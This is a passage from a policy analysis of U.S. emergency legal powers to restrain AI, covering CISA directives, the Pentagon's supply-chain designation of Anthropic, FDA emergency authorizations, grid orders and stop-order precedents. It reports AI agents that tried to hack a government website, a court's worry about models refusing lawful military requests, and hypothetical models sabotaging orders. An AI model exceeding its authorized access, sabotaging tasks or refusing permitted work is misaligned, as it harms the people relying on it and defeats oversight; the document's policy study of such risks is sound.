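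CISA has even less control over an agent that attacks from outside. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The agents read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and the company found no sign that they had reached private data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they also tried to hack an Education Department website. An emergency directive could have required those agencies to strengthen their defenses, but it could not have made OpenAI stop its agents.

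### CISA's capacity in 2026

CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. In October 2026, it began a yearlong review of its services as it rebuilt, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The next month it gave its staff an internal plan for responding quickly to major threats.

A small team can write a directive in an evening, but the follow-up takes far more people, because specialists must answer agencies' questions, check their reports and help remove intruders. CISA struggled with this even before the cuts. Defense Daily's *SolarWinds Breach Revealed Shortcomings At CISA, DHS IG Report Shows* reports that it had too few staff, too little secure office space and no secure communications system. CISA received more than $138 million from 2020 to 2024 to retain specialists, but auditors found that it had not targeted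 the bonuses narrowly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025). CISA could therefore probably still issue a directive within hours, but it might be slow to notice that an agency had left an AI agent running.

Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which could add to CISA's workload because the agency is supposed to help the Treasury run it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noted that the order left open who would take part, how the clearinghouse would confirm reported flaws and how it would distribute fixes. If AI tools find flaws faster, CISA will have more catalog entries to write and agencies will have more to patch.

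On November 30, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported numerous incidents in which hackers used AI agents to automate intrusions, including at federal civilian agencies. CISA found that the agents used familiar techniques to exploit familiar flaws, but worked faster and attacked more targets. A two-day patching deadline protects agencies less when an attacker can try all of them on the first day.

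### Why few companies sue

Emergency directives have met almost no litigation, mainly because they bind federal agencies. An agency that objects to one can complain to the White House, but it can't realistically sue another part of the executive branch. A software maker can sue, but the directive doesn't order it to do anything, and it usually shares CISA's interest in getting customers to install the fix quickly.

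The exception was a binding directive meant to remove a company's products permanently. In September 2017 the department told agencies to start removing software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, after 90 days unless it told them otherwise. Kaspersky sued in December, days after President Trump had signed a defense law in which Congress also banned the software. In November 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the ban and dismissed the challenge to the directive, because striking down the directive would not have let agencies buy the software again. A year later Congress added a clause confirming that the department does not have to notify a private company before issuing a binding directive.

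An AI developer would have little reason to sue if its model were disconnected from federal networks for two weeks while it fixed a flaw. It would have much more reason if CISA kept the model off those networks indefinitely without saying what would end the ban. The developer could then cite the statute's requirement that an emergency directive last no longer than necessary.

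## Supply-chain designations and procurement bans

The government can also stop buying from a supplier, including for the military and intelligence systems that CISA's directives do not cover. Most federal contracts let an agency end them whenever it likes. An agency can suspend a contractor it suspects of serious misconduct, which bars the company from new contracts with every agency while officials investigate. Neither step does much about a product that other contractors have built into their own software. For example, the limits on subcontracting with a suspended company exempt ordinary off-the-shelf products. Two laws on supply-chain risk address products built in this way.

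### Section 3252 and section 4713

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 (2011) | Section 4713 of Title 41 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | Any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | An agency's information technology in general |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
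| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone if national security is urgently at stake |
| Where the company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days |

Both laws require a report to Congress and a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under section 3252, the report must discuss the less intrusive measures officials considered, and Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the department's under secretary for intelligence. Neither law requires a judge to approve the exclusion beforehand.

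Congress wrote section 3252 with counterfeit parts and malicious code in mind. In March 2026 the Pentagon used that law and a second one against Anthropic because of a contract dispute.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

The military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

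That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic could not see what the military did with the model and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

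According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesperson said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier should have any say over lawful military uses of its product.

### From ultimatum to designation

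On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, but he never did.

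Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The government then took three separate measures:

- At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, including the Pentagon, got six months to phase it out.
- A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.
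- On March 4 Anthropic received formal notice of designations under both laws, signed the day before. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Civilian agencies cut off Claude fastest. On February 27 the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its platform for offering AI models to other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week.

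The effects went well beyond what either law covers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The California case

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures on March 26, but her injunction did not cover the separate section 4713 designation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

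On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. Judge Lin held that the section 3252 designation was also unlawful, because that law targets covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Officials had also skipped required steps. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the research under secretary, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

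Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might instead hide something harmful in a future version. Judge Lin answered that the department tests each model and decides when to install it. Testing can miss such a flaw, but the government accepted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other developer's opaque model. The risk was therefore a stronger reason for stricter checks on every supplier than for excluding one.

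The remaining claim was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Judge Lin treated this as direct evidence that officials were punishing the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that the government had violated due process by acting without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond.

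The judge rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, finding that the company had not shown that the president lacked the power to order all agencies to stop using its products. A future president could therefore probably order agencies to stop using a model by the same means, provided the reason was lawful and the company got a hearing when time allowed.

### The D.C. Circuit case

In the section 4713 case, by contrast, three judges refused on April 8 to pause the designation while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly. At the argument on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach",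 Whitford (2026) reported.

Because this designation rested on a different law, Anthropic's August victory in California did not remove it. On September 3 the Pentagon said the designation still stood.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s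 blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the laws partly explains the difference. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" planning sabotage, and a company that openly limits its product is hard to describe that way. Section 4713 covers manipulation by anyone, which leaves more room for the Pentagon's argument that a supplier could make a system refuse orders.

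The courts also interpreted the same events differently. Judge Lin noted that the refusals the government cited had occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the general danger that a model might refuse at a critical moment. On speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. On notice, it found that Anthropic had been told promptly and had a fair chance to object. Anthropic complained in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it received the full determination only on March 19, 15 days after the ban took effect.

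Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes the best case for deference. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that judges can review national security claims, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else but a weaker one for a designation, although the Pentagon could argue that switching suppliers would not remove Claude from its contractors' software. Judge Lin replied that Michael never raised this concern in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules cover subcontractors. The second point is less persuasive because off-the-shelf products are exempt.

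Anthropic's strongest argument is that officials treated it as both indispensable and a threat. Judge Lin thought that threatening to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. This inconsistency is only somewhat damaging to the government, since a supplier the military can't replace is also the one whose failure would do the most harm. An email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, is more damaging. Michael wrote of the contract, "I think we are very close here". A signed contract would not stop a saboteur, so Michael does not seem to have thought he was dealing with one. The email fits the D.C. Circuit's account better, because it suggests that the Pentagon mainly wanted a contract term.

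### Days to impose and days to undo

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after the first ban |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post; agencies begin cutting access | February 27 | 0 |
| Anthropic receives both formal designations | March 4 | 5 |
| Anthropic sues in both courts | March 9 | 10 |
| Judge Lin blocks the section 3252 designation and both posted orders | March 26 | 27 |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the section 4713 designation | April 8 | 40 |
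| Judge Lin rules for Anthropic | August 27 | 181 |
| D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation | September 25 | 210 |
| Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | October 13 | 228 |

The formal designations took two working days to prepare. Anthropic won its first injunction 22 days after receiving them, as long as the steel companies needed in 1952. The section 4713 designation has lasted far longer, and by late November the full court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

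The Pentagon used two laws at once, which made its ban much harder to remove. Contractors also had reason to go further than the law required. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

### Excluding a dangerous model

The dispute was not a safety emergency. Hegseth chose the three-day deadline himself, no accident or attack had occurred, and the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. A department that believed a model was sabotaging its systems would want it gone within hours. The phase-out was long because replacing a model that staff and contractors use every day takes time, as it would in a real emergency.

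Suppose a model that runs military supply software starts altering orders. The Pentagon could switch it off on its own systems that day without using either law. It might then use section 4713 to remove the model from contractors' systems. If hackers had taken over the model, the law's definition of supply-chain risk would fit well. If the model had gone wrong by itself, no "person" would have sabotaged anything, and the Pentagon would have to argue that someone could exploit the fault. No court has considered that argument.

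Real urgency would make it easier for the government to justify acting without advance notice. Judge Lin accepted that officials may sometimes act first and hear objections later, as when they freeze a suspected terrorist group's money. A ban might also survive a procedural mistake. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had wrongly denied advance notice to Hesai, a Chinese company it had listed as a military company, but left the listing in place while officials corrected the mistake.

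Temporary measures are also easier to defend in court. Judge Lin dismissed one of Anthropic's claims against five agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. The department had suspended Claude "until further guidance". In an emergency, an agency would be wise to suspend a model, record the technical evidence and delay any permanent ban.

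A ban might put commercial pressure on a developer to fix a model that it can still sell to everyone else, but Anthropic kept its two limits despite expecting to lose billions of dollars.

The case could also make the next emergency harder to detect. Officials depend on developers to tell them where a model is unreliable, as Amodei did when he told the Pentagon that models were unreliable for autonomous weapons. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's measures would discourage such frankness. A developer with a large military contract now has a reason to hesitate before reporting that its model is unfit for a task the Pentagon wants done.

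## Emergency authorizations and emergency stop orders

The Pentagon can stop using an AI model, but it can't stop the developer from selling that model to everyone else. To take a product away from all its users, the government needs the power to prohibit it, which regulators have for aircraft, nuclear reactors and driverless cars. Emergency law also includes powers to permit the use of products that the law would normally keep off the market. Comparing these two kinds of power helps explain why an agency can authorize a barely tested drug in a day but has no direct way to halt an AI model.

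### Emergency use authorization

Companies normally need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug or vaccine. They must provide substantial evidence that it works, usually from large clinical trials, and the FDA's review alone often takes six months or more. In 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress created a faster route, the emergency use authorization (EUA), for drugs, vaccines and medical devices, including diagnostic tests.

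1. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, Defense or Homeland Security determines that a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat has caused an emergency or could cause one.
2. The health secretary declares that the situation justifies emergency use of a type of product, such as tests. This is separate from a declaration under the National Emergencies Act.
3. A company or government agency asks the FDA to authorize a particular product.
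4. The FDA decides whether the threat is serious or life-threatening, whether the product "may be effective", whether its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and whether an adequate approved alternative is available.
5. The FDA sets conditions, such as fact sheets for patients and reports of side effects.

"May be effective" is a much lower standard than substantial evidence, and laboratory results or a small trial can meet it. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, which can make the test stricter, especially for a vaccine that healthy people will take. The FDA can revoke an authorization if the product no longer meets the criteria or if public health requires it. Otherwise the authorization lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration. Congress committed these decisions to the agency's discretion, so rejected applicants and worried doctors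 have little chance of overturning them in court.

### Three COVID-19 decisions

The health secretary issued the declaration for COVID-19 tests on February 4, 2020, and the FDA authorized the first test the same day. The test, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was faulty, and many state laboratories could not get valid results from it. The declaration had also made it harder for hospitals and universities to offer their own tests. The FDA had usually let laboratories use tests they developed themselves without its approval, but during a declared emergency it expected them to apply for an authorization. On February 29 it let qualified laboratories start testing before it had ruled on their applications.

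On March 28, a day after the health secretary extended the approach to drugs, the FDA authorized the use of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine from the national stockpile for hospitalized patients who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was mostly laboratory work and small studies, and President Trump had publicly praised hydroxychloroquine. In early June a large British trial found no benefit. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work and could harm the heart. Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine because the FDA had long ago approved it for malaria and lupus.

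Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorization of the first vaccine on November 20, 2020, and the FDA granted it on December 11, 21 days later. Their trial had about 44,000 participants and found the vaccine 95 percent effective. The FDA had told manufacturers in October that it wanted a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, and its outside advisers debated the data in public the day before the decision. The FDA applied the same legal standard it had used for hydroxychloroquine, but this time it had insisted on far stronger evidence.

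The FDA's power to issue emergency use authorizations already covers some AI. In June 2020 the FDA authorized software from CLEW Medical that used machine learning to identify intensive care patients likely to deteriorate. But a chatbot or a coding agent is not a medical product, and its developer needs no approval to release it, so the FDA has no authorization to grant or revoke.

### Orders that keep power plants running

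Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, gives the Energy Secretary a comparable power over electricity. The Secretary can order almost any temporary change to how the grid operates, with or without a hearing, after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or equipment, or "other causes". Under a 2015 amendment, an order can override environmental rules for 90 days at a time, and the Secretary can renew it.

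The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events that prompted such orders from 2000 to October 1, 2026, 23 of them storms, heat waves or other weather. The shortest order it found, during a Texas heat wave in September 2023, let power plants exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

The department began using the power in a new way on May 23, 2025, when it ordered Consumers Energy to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available, eight days before the plant was due to close. Later orders stopped six other plants from retiring, five of them coal-fired. The grid operator does not appear to have asked for help in any of these cases. The department has renewed the Campbell order every 90 days, and the latest order, the seventh, issued on November 13, 2026, runs until February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials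 order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026).

Officials cited data centers as one reason for these emergency measures, alongside plant closures, severe weather and thin reserves. PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) notes that President Trump's January 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency referred to growing demand from AI. The sixth Campbell order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), quotes a presidential order on the growth of AI data centers and cites warnings from the organization that sets reliability standards for the grid.

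The evidence of a long-term problem is much stronger than the evidence of an emergency. In July 2025 the department forecast that electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers accounting for 50 of them. In its worst case, customers would lose power for 817 hours a year, up from 8.1. But the department also explained that grid operators would not let this happen. The figure represented data center growth that the grid could not serve, and operators could connect fewer data centers instead.

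A federal appeals court in Washington struck down the first Campbell order on September 11, 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard, writing for all three judges, called the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". She held that it applies when a risk to the grid calls for immediate action by the department in particular, and that states are mainly responsible for planning enough supply. The court warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

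The court struck down the order 386 days after it expired. Two months after the ruling, the Department of Energy issued the seventh such order. By then, it had asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from West Virginia and 12 other states, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

The department's best argument for the renewals is that restarting a closed coal plant requires rehiring workers and renewing contracts and permits, so closing one for even a few months could make it unavailable in the next cold snap. Officials also say the orders prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives, and they point out that Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during the storms of early 2026. That output shows the plant was useful, but it doesn't show that there would have been blackouts without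 it.

*The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis, 2026) argues that households across the Midwest will bear the cost of the orders even if a court overturns them. The owner of the Michigan coal plant said in November that it had spent more than $300 million, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026).

### Cutting a data center off from the grid

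The Department of Energy can also use Section 202(c) to impose requirements on data centers. On January 24, 2026, as a winter storm approached, the Texas grid operator asked the department for authority to make data centers and other large customers run their backup generators as a last resort. The department agreed the same day, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

In May, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, expected hot weather while many power plants were closed for maintenance. PJM (2026) asked the department to let utilities disconnect data centers from the grid so that the data centers would switch to their own generators. It applied on a Sunday, and Utility Dive reports that the department issued a three-day order on Monday. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how much operators have used such generators.

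A government might try to stop a dangerous model this way, by cutting power to the data center that runs it. Under the September ruling, the danger would have to be to the electricity supply, so a model that was helping someone design a virus would not qualify. A hijacked data center might qualify, because its power use can change quickly. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, warns that an attacker could repeatedly start and stop gigawatt-scale computing jobs, swinging demand faster than the grid can adjust.

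In that case, an order to disconnect the data center would fit the statute well. But the orders so far have been meant to keep data centers running on their own generators, which would keep a model running too. To stop the model, the department would also have to forbid the owner from using the generators. Nobody has tested whether section 202(c) allows that once the data center is off the grid and no longer endangers it.

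### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA prohibited flights of the model on March 13, 135 days after the first crash.

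The law allowed the FAA to act much sooner. The agency can issue an order without notice or a hearing when its administrator believes an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The delay came from how officials read the evidence. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the model the day after the second crash and European regulators did so a day later, while the FAA's acting head was still saying the data did not justify a grounding. He changed his mind when satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two flights.

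The FAA's power depends on licenses. An aircraft model needs a type certificate, each plane needs an airworthiness certificate, and each airline needs an operating certificate. The order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX prohibited flights but left these certificates in place. Airlines obeyed it because the FAA controls the licenses they need to stay in business. The order lasted 616 days, until the FAA approved Boeing's fix in November 2020.

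### Nuclear plants and driverless cars

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor in the United States. It can change, suspend or revoke a license with an order that takes effect immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if a violation was willful. The plant's owner can then demand a hearing, and can ask for the order to be lifted in the meantime on the grounds that it rests on mere suspicion or a mistake.

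On March 31, 1987, about a week after a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down. No reactor there restarted until two years later. Orders can also cover a whole industry. On February 25, 2002, 167 days after the September 11 attacks, the Commission ordered every operating nuclear power plant to improve its security. It did not finish the corresponding general rule until 2009.

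California's case against Cruise, a driverless-car company, is the closest of the three to an AI emergency because software was driving. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Twenty-two days later, on October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human in the car, effective immediately.

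The department spent much of the 22 days finding out what had happened. It said Cruise had shown it only the part of the video up to the first stop at a meeting the day after the accident, and that it received the rest on October 13. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by the company later concluded that employees had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. A regulator investigating an AI developer would depend even more on the company for information, because few accidents inside a data center have witnesses.

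The suspension applied only in California, and was possible only because the state requires a permit for driverless cars. Cruise could legally have continued in Texas and Arizona, but it stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It never resumed them in San Francisco, and General Motors abandoned the business in December 2024.

### Section 606 of the Communications Act

No agency licenses AI models, so an official who wanted to stop one would have to look for a law that lets the government close something related to it. The most drastic such law is Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934.

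Section 706(c) of the Communications Act lets the president, after proclaiming a national emergency, close or take over radio stations, as well as any device that emits certain radio waves and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The Institute for Law & AI suggests that "device" could arguably include most of the computers and data centers used for AI, but doubts that a president will try to use the power this way. Its doubts seem right, because Congress added the wording about devices in 1951 to stop enemy bombers from steering by American transmitters, and AI data centers are no use for navigation.

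The Institute also describes the radio power as never used, but on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt relied on section 606 to let a federal board control or close radio stations.

Another part, which Congress added in January 1942, fits data centers better. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or take over the facility and pay the owner just compensation. The Act defines wire communication to include the equipment and services that support it, so the provision might cover a data center that answers users' questions over fiber-optic cables. The provision is harder to apply to a cluster that only trains models.

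But this part requires the president to proclaim a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States. A foreign government's AI attack on the power grid could qualify, but a California company losing control of its own model would not. A president could issue the proclamation in a day, and the company would then ask a judge whether Congress meant in 1942 to allow the closure of a data center. Under the major questions doctrine, the company would have a good chance of winning unless the military threat was obvious.

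### Asking a judge for a stop order

Officials who lack the power to stop an activity themselves can ask a court to stop it. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two, sometimes without hearing the other side, but the government has to show that the defendant is probably breaking a law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek such an order when it believes a company is violating consumer protection law or is about to. It mostly does this to shut down frauds. To stop a dangerous model, it could argue that releasing the model was an "unfair" practice. It would have to show that the release was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the FTC can act on likely harm and has acted against companies whose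 products other people misused.

The remedies can be drastic. Several companies have agreed in FTC settlements to delete models built with illegally collected data, and in December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. But those cases took months or years to investigate, and no court has ruled that releasing a powerful general model is unfair. The Institute regards the approach as a possible stopgap. It does not help when a developer uses a model only for its own research, because the developer is not selling it to consumers.

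The Justice Department has a more encouraging precedent in the Coreflood case. Coreflood was a malicious program that had infected a very large number of computers and was stealing bank passwords. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the department replace the criminals' control servers and send infected computers a command that stopped the program. Officials could seek a similar order against an AI agent that was spreading between computers, if they knew a command that would stop it. Unlike the Coreflood criminals, who never came to court, an AI developer would send lawyers to contest the order.

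Other laws fit less well. The department can seek an injunction against developing biological weapons or helping someone develop them, but a company that releases a general model seldom knows that a particular user is building such a weapon. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leader of a railroad strike on the broad ground that the government may ask a court to clear obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. Government lawyers might cite that case against a model that was disabling railways or payment systems, but they would have little recent support for applying it to a model that had not yet done damage.

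For a developer about to publish its weights, the best comparison is probably *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge issued a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. The government abandoned the case in September, after a newspaper published similar information. The injunction lasted long enough to be useful, but it relied on a law that forbids revealing secret nuclear data, and Congress has passed no equivalent for model weights. An order against publishing weights would also become pointless once someone else published them, as the injunction did.

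### Whether emergency law loosens faster than it tightens

These cases suggest that the government can lift restrictions quickly in an emergency but imposes them slowly, though the evidence on speed alone is mixed.

| Measure | Effect | Start of the count | Days until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First COVID-19 test | Loosens | Declaration for tests | 0 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Loosens | Declaration for drugs | 1 |
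| First COVID-19 vaccine | Loosens | Company's application | 21 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Tightens | Second crash | 3 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Tightens | First crash | 135 |
| Cruise driverless cars | Tightens | Pedestrian's injury | 22 |
| Security at nuclear plants | Tightens | September 11 attacks | 167 |
| Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | Tightens | Government's letter | 0 |
| Sanctions on VTB bank | Tightens | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 0 |

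The counts are not strictly comparable. Counts for permissions start from an official declaration or a company's application, so they leave out the months it took to develop a vaccine, while counts for accidents include the time officials needed to work out the cause. Once officials had decided, they could put nearly all these measures into effect within a day, whether they were permitting an activity or stopping it. Any asymmetry is in how many activities the government can stop at all.

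A company hurt by a ban has reason to sue because it knows it has lost money, and it can afford lawyers, while the costs of permission are usually spread thinly across many people. Consumers Energy, which might have been expected to oppose the Campbell orders, joined the case on the government's side. Its lawyer told the court that any order should not undermine its ability to recover its costs from customers, according to Canary Media. Three states and several environmental groups sued instead, and they waited 414 days for a ruling. Anthropic waited 171 days for its August victory in California, and it had won a preliminary injunction long before that.

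This explains how long measures last better than how soon they begin, since officials can impose a ban before anyone goes to court. The prospect of a lawsuit may make officials hesitate, but companies don't always sue. Boeing did not sue over the grounding, and Nvidia did not sue over the letter it received. Both companies needed their regulators' goodwill afterward.

**Due process.** The Constitution generally entitles a company to a hearing when the government takes away its property or license. A company has no similar right when the government gives a competitor permission to do something. In a real emergency, the hearing can come after the government acts. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately halt surface mining that endangered the public, with a prompt hearing afterward. Due process therefore causes an agency little delay when the danger is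 genuine, but it matters more when there is no real emergency, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Emergency authorizations and stop orders are hard to apply to AI mainly because AI models don't need a license. It is illegal to sell or operate a drug, an airliner or a reactor until a regulator approves it, so in a crisis the regulator can grant approval early or withdraw it. This is why the FDA could grant the hydroxychloroquine authorization in a day and revoke it in a day. Anyone may train and release an AI model without approval, so in an emergency there is no ban to lift or permission to withdraw.

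Congress can authorize emergency stop orders without creating a licensing system. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of the affected part of the mine. A workplace safety inspector who finds an equally urgent danger in a factory has to ask a federal court for an order, because Congress did not give that inspector the authority to act alone. Congress could therefore let an agency halt an AI system that posed an imminent danger without first requiring every developer to get a license, although the agency would know much less about the system than the FAA knows about an airliner.

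Industry support seems to affect when officials use a power more than whether they have it. Companies and grid operators often ask for permission and seldom ask for a ban. PJM got its order in a day because it had asked for one. Boeing recommended suspending 737 MAX flights on the day the FAA grounded the plane, after much of the world had already done so. Industry opposition can also stop much milder steps than a ban, as when President Trump canceled the signing of a voluntary review process for AI models in May 2026. But the Energy Department kept the coal plants open without any request from grid operators, and California suspended Cruise without the company's consent.

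### The counterexamples

The export letters and sanctions are the strongest evidence against a general asymmetry, because both take effect the day officials decide to act. Congress gave the president wide discretion over foreign trade, and courts are reluctant to interfere with it. The February 2020 rules on COVID-19 tests are a smaller counterexample within emergency authorization law, because declaring an emergency left hospital laboratories with less freedom than before. The Campbell orders also fit the asymmetry only partly, because they relaxed pollution rules but forced an owner to keep running a plant it wanted to close.

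A narrower version of the claim holds up. The government can use emergency law to quickly tighten restrictions on targets that are foreign, licensed or selling to the government, but it has few quick ways to restrain other private American companies. For example, the Energy Department can within a day order a power plant to keep supplying data centers, but the Institute for Progress expects that binding rules on the risks data centers pose to the grid are unlikely to take effect before 2028.

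The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models are the hardest case for even this narrower claim, because they took a domestic company's product off the American market. But the controls depended on the company having foreign users, and a developer that kept a dangerous model in-house with American staff would not have any.

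## How courts have limited emergency measures

Officials who want to restrain an American company in a crisis, but have no law written for that purpose, may stretch an older one, and the company can sue. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has blocked or struck down a national ban on evictions, a vaccine rule for large employers and worldwide tariffs, each time because Congress had not authorized the measure. The eviction ban and the tariffs had been in force for most of a year when the Court ruled.

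### How a challenge proceeds

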